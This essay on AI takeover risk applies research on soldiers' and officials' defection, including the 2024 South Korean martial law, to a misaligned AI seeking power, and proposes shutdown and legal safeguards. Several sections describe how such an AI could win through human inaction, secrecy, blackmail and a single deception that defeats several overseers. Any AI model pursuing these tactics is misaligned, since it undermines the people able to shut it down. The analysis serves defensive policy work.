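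Soldiers in South Korea recently held back without joining anyone or needing an offer from the opposition. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops and police to stop the National Assembly from voting to lift it. The Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), found that he ordered the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag people out. Soldiers broke windows to get in, but the lawmakers still held their vote, which the court credited to public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by the military and police. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, various commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse.

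### Generals and ordinary soldiers

Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, studied how soldiers in Syria, Bahrain and Yemen responded to the 2011 uprisings. They found that senior officers weigh the prospects of regime change, while ordinary soldiers treat service as a job and leave when they can.

Koehler and Albrecht describe junior officers in much the same way. Junior officers have no stake in political power, and they work closely with soldiers who may sympathize with the protesters. They don't want to put down an uprising, at least while it is peaceful, and their commanders have to allow for the risk that they will disobey. (Albrecht worked on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.)

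Albrecht and Ohl's finding may apply less well to generals facing an AI challenger than to ordinary soldiers. A general weighing the prospects of regime change has to ask what the challenger would do with him, and an AI may be unable to give a believable answer. An ordinary soldier who wants to get home safely doesn't need one. A government fighting an AI might therefore keep its high command but lose its ordinary soldiers. But the evidence comes from three Arab autocracies in a single year, and soldiers in other countries may see their service as more than a job.

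### Specialized units and loyalty

Earlier studies found that rulers who split their security forces to prevent coups tend to suffer more defections. Dworschak argues that the effect depends on why the forces are split. India also has many separate forces, but they exist to do different jobs, such as fighting insurgents or deterring Pakistan. Soldiers trained and equipped for the threat they face expect to win, so they are less tempted to join the other side.

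To test this, Dworschak used data on 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, with one observation for each year of a campaign (928 in all). The measure of specialization is

2√j + Σs²

where j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each one's share of all personnel. A country with one force scores 3. A country with four forces, one of them far larger than the rest, scores about 5. The formula favors unequal sizes because a small unit beside a large army is probably there for a special task, being too weak to stop a coup.

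The statistical model estimates the chance that some part of the security forces switches sides in a given year. In the model, the effect of specialization can vary with a country's underlying coup risk, and each country has its own baseline. Dworschak reports the first row of the table. The other rows follow from the published estimates, with the other variables held at their medians.

| Risk of a coup | Chance of side-switching with one force | Chance at a medium level of specialization |
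|---|---|---|
| Very low | 76% | 14% |
| About average | 39% | 16% |
| Very high | 3% | 21% |

The fall from 76% to 14% describes an extreme case. The effect is smaller at an average risk of a coup, and where the risk is very high, having more forces is associated with more side-switching. India has all the highest specialization scores, and excluding it weakens the result slightly.

This finding transfers only partly to an AI challenger, even though it concerns the government's own forces. Dworschak argues that specialized soldiers stay because they think they can beat the challenger. Riot police trained to control crowds would not have that confidence against an AI, though a unit trained to isolate networks and shut down data centers might. The data also count only soldiers who openly went over to the opposition, so they don't show whether specialization prevents desertion or foot-dragging.

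### Working slowly for fear of later punishment

Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model officials who put little effort into orders that might get them punished one day. A ruler chooses a policy, which may be illegal, and a large number of administrators each decide how hard to work on it. They risk punishment for illegal work, but only after the ruler has lost power. In one example, an administrator chooses the effort e that maximizes

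2e − 0.5e² − T × (0.5e + e²)

- The first two terms are what effort is worth to him in itself.
- T is the chance that someone will hold him accountable. It is zero for a legal order. For an illegal one it falls as the administrators' average effort rises, because their work helps to keep the ruler in power.
- The bracket is the penalty, which grows with his own effort.

An administrator given a legal order chooses an effort of 2. An illegal order has two stable outcomes, and whichever one the administrators expect is the one they bring about. If they all work hard, the ruler is likely to survive, the chance of punishment is about 3%, and each chooses an effort of 1.876. If they all make little effort, the chance of punishment is about 84% and each chooses 0.592.

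The ruler may therefore prefer a legal policy that his officials carry out properly to an illegal one that they barely carry out. In the example, to avoid the low-effort outcome he would give up about 1.4 units of what he wants, but to avoid the high-effort outcome he would give up only 0.12. So officials' expectations of each other can restrain him more than the penalty itself does.

Events in Seoul suggest that such fears are reasonable. In December 2025 the Constitutional Court removed the police chief because he had "actively disrupted" the legislature (Newsday, 2025). Nine months later a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). These penalties came too late to explain what anyone did on the night of the martial law declaration. Dragu and Polborn also don't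 test their model on data.

Whether the model transfers depends on who would do the punishing. If a government orders its staff to fight an AI, and they expect the AI to punish them if it wins, they could all end up holding back, unless the AI would punish everyone equally however hard they had fought. Dragu and Polborn similarly argue that officials whose punishment could not get any worse will do anything to keep the regime in power.

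The model could also describe people who already take orders from an AI. They would have reason to work slowly if they thought humans might return to power and hold them responsible. Dragu and Polborn assume that no ruler lasts forever, which is true of humans. If people believed an AI would last forever, T would be zero and they would work as hard as they would for a lawful government.

Models of defection transfer best to a misaligned AI challenger when the punishment an official fears comes from her own side. An engineer who disconnects a data center because of a false alarm might lose her job or face prosecution. Her fear of those consequences doesn't depend on the AI's goals, promises or plans for the world.

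### What carries over, and where it stops

Findings about grievance, pay, supervision and the chance to leave are the most likely to carry over to an AI challenger, because they describe how a government treats the people who serve it. An army that already resented its government would still resent it after an AI appeared. Kingma Neu (2018) finds that a military is more likely to defect if the ruler has damaged its ability to do its job, for example by promoting officers for loyalty or setting up rival forces. In Dworschak's results, side-switching is less common in countries that spend more on their militaries.

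Other findings from the same research also depend on who the challenger is. Kingma Neu finds that larger protest movements produce more military defections because their size shows popular support, but an AI might have no crowd behind it. She also finds that a divided army is less able to control what follows. In Bangladesh in 1990, junior officers deserted the president while senior officers stood by him. The army was too divided to dominate the transition, and civilians took charge. If the challenger were an AI, a divided army might allow the AI to take charge instead.

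Whether soldiers can leave also depends partly on the challenger. A deserter needs somewhere to go, and most rebellions leave other countries, or at least his own village, out of the fighting. If soldiers thought that an AI would soon control the whole world, they would gain little by running away.

None of these findings applies where machines have replaced the soldiers. War Room (2024), a US Army War College publication, points out that autonomous systems attract totalitarian regimes partly because the regimes then depend less on soldiers who might turn against them. Forethought worries that replacing soldiers would leave nobody to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

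Automation could also make defection more abrupt. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 5% chance of deserting, the government loses about 50 and can fight on. If one AI system runs 1,000 drones and has a 5% chance of being misaligned and turning on the government, the expected loss is the same, but the government loses either no drones or all of them at once. Real soldiers' choices aren't independent, because soldiers influence each other, but desertion takes time to spread and a commander can sometimes stop it.

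People might also have no time to choose. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre describes a possible future in which combat moves too fast for humans to respond, so they have to leave the decisions to machines. People might also not know that they have a choice. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) considers systems that could carry out their plans without humanity noticing. Dragu and Polborn expect human rulers to hide illegal policies so that their officials won't resist. An AI would have the same reason for secrecy, because a technician who thinks he is doing routine maintenance can't refuse to help a takeover.

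### If the AI needs only inaction

An AI might only need most people not to stop it. Even if Steckler is right that it couldn't disable most military equipment, it could still win by persuading the crews not to fight. Passive defection might then matter more for an AI than for human challengers, who usually need active supporters as well.

Waiting is common even in human crises. Koehler and Albrecht identified 77 mass uprisings that threatened the survival of undemocratic regimes between 1945 and 2014, and the military staged a coup in only 22. In the other cases, some armies fought for the ruler, but Koehler and Albrecht note that officers often wait out the crisis. Waiting requires no plan or accomplices, and an officer can easily explain it afterwards.

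How much an AI gains from people's inaction depends on how many people have to act to stop it. Suppose five people could help shut it down, and each has an independent 30% chance of acting in time.

| How many of the five must act | Chance that they stop the AI |
|---|---|
| Any one | 83% |
| At least three | 16% |
| All five | 0.2% |

The AI can count on somebody hesitating if all five people have to act, but if one is enough, it needs all five to stay passive, which is much harder to arrange. If a single deception would fool all five, however, they provide no more protection than one person, and the chance that at least one acts falls from 83% to 30%.

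Soldiers in Seoul protected an elected parliament by moving slowly, but the same reluctance to follow orders could protect a misaligned AI. Operators told to disconnect it might delay for equally decent reasons, such as concern for a hospital that relied on it. A supervisor might struggle to tell whether an operator had looked away on purpose or just hadn't noticed anything wrong.

### What governments and developers could do

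The suggestions below are inferences from these models and cases, because nobody has been able to test them against an AI's bid for power.

Governments and AI companies could decide in advance who has the authority to shut a system down, and let those people act without waiting for an order that an AI might block or forge. The table suggests that one person should be able to stop a dangerous system, even if starting it takes several. This would make mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each of five people had a 2% chance of wrongly stopping the system in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 10%.

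A right to refuse unlawful orders wouldn't be enough against a misaligned AI. South Korean law requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. The defense ministry is working on a change that would require soldiers to object first and allow them to refuse in certain cases, according to 김 (2026), in *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능*. The change would help against another president like Yoon, but if soldiers were ordered to shut down an AI, an objection could use up the only hours in which a shutdown was still possible. The law would therefore need to make clear beforehand that the shutdown order was legal.

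People who act in good faith would also need protection if they turn out to be wrong. In Dragu and Polborn's example, cutting the chance of punishment by a quarter at every level of effort removes the low-effort outcome, and effort settles at about 1.92. Real officials won't match those numbers, but the example shows how a modest legal protection could have a large effect if it changed what people expected of their colleagues. Forethought proposes letting national security whistleblowers talk to Congress, logging the government's use of AI, and automatically flagging suspicious behavior to oversight bodies. These proposals mainly target people who misuse AI, but they could also expose a misaligned system that couldn't alter the logs.

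Pay and working conditions also matter. The staff who watch an AI system overnight probably have more in common with Albrecht and Ohl's ordinary soldiers than with generals. If they are bored, badly paid and used to ignoring alarms, an AI wouldn't have to offer them anything to get them to stand aside.

People who have already wavered need to be able to confess without a heavy penalty. Suppose an official has taken an AI's money. He thinks that if he keeps quiet, he has a 30% chance of being caught and losing 10, so his expected loss is 3. If he would lose 8 by confessing, he stays silent, and the AI can go on blackmailing him. If he would lose only 2, he does better to confess, and investigators learn about the AI while they can still act.

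Dragu and Polborn find that leniency has its own risk, because officials who expect an amnesty are more willing to carry out illegal orders. They suggest that punishment for serving a past regime may need to focus on crimes committed near its end, so that people who committed crimes earlier still have something to lose by committing more. A government facing an AI could similarly pardon people who report their involvement before a fixed deadline and keep the full penalty for anyone who keeps helping the AI after that.
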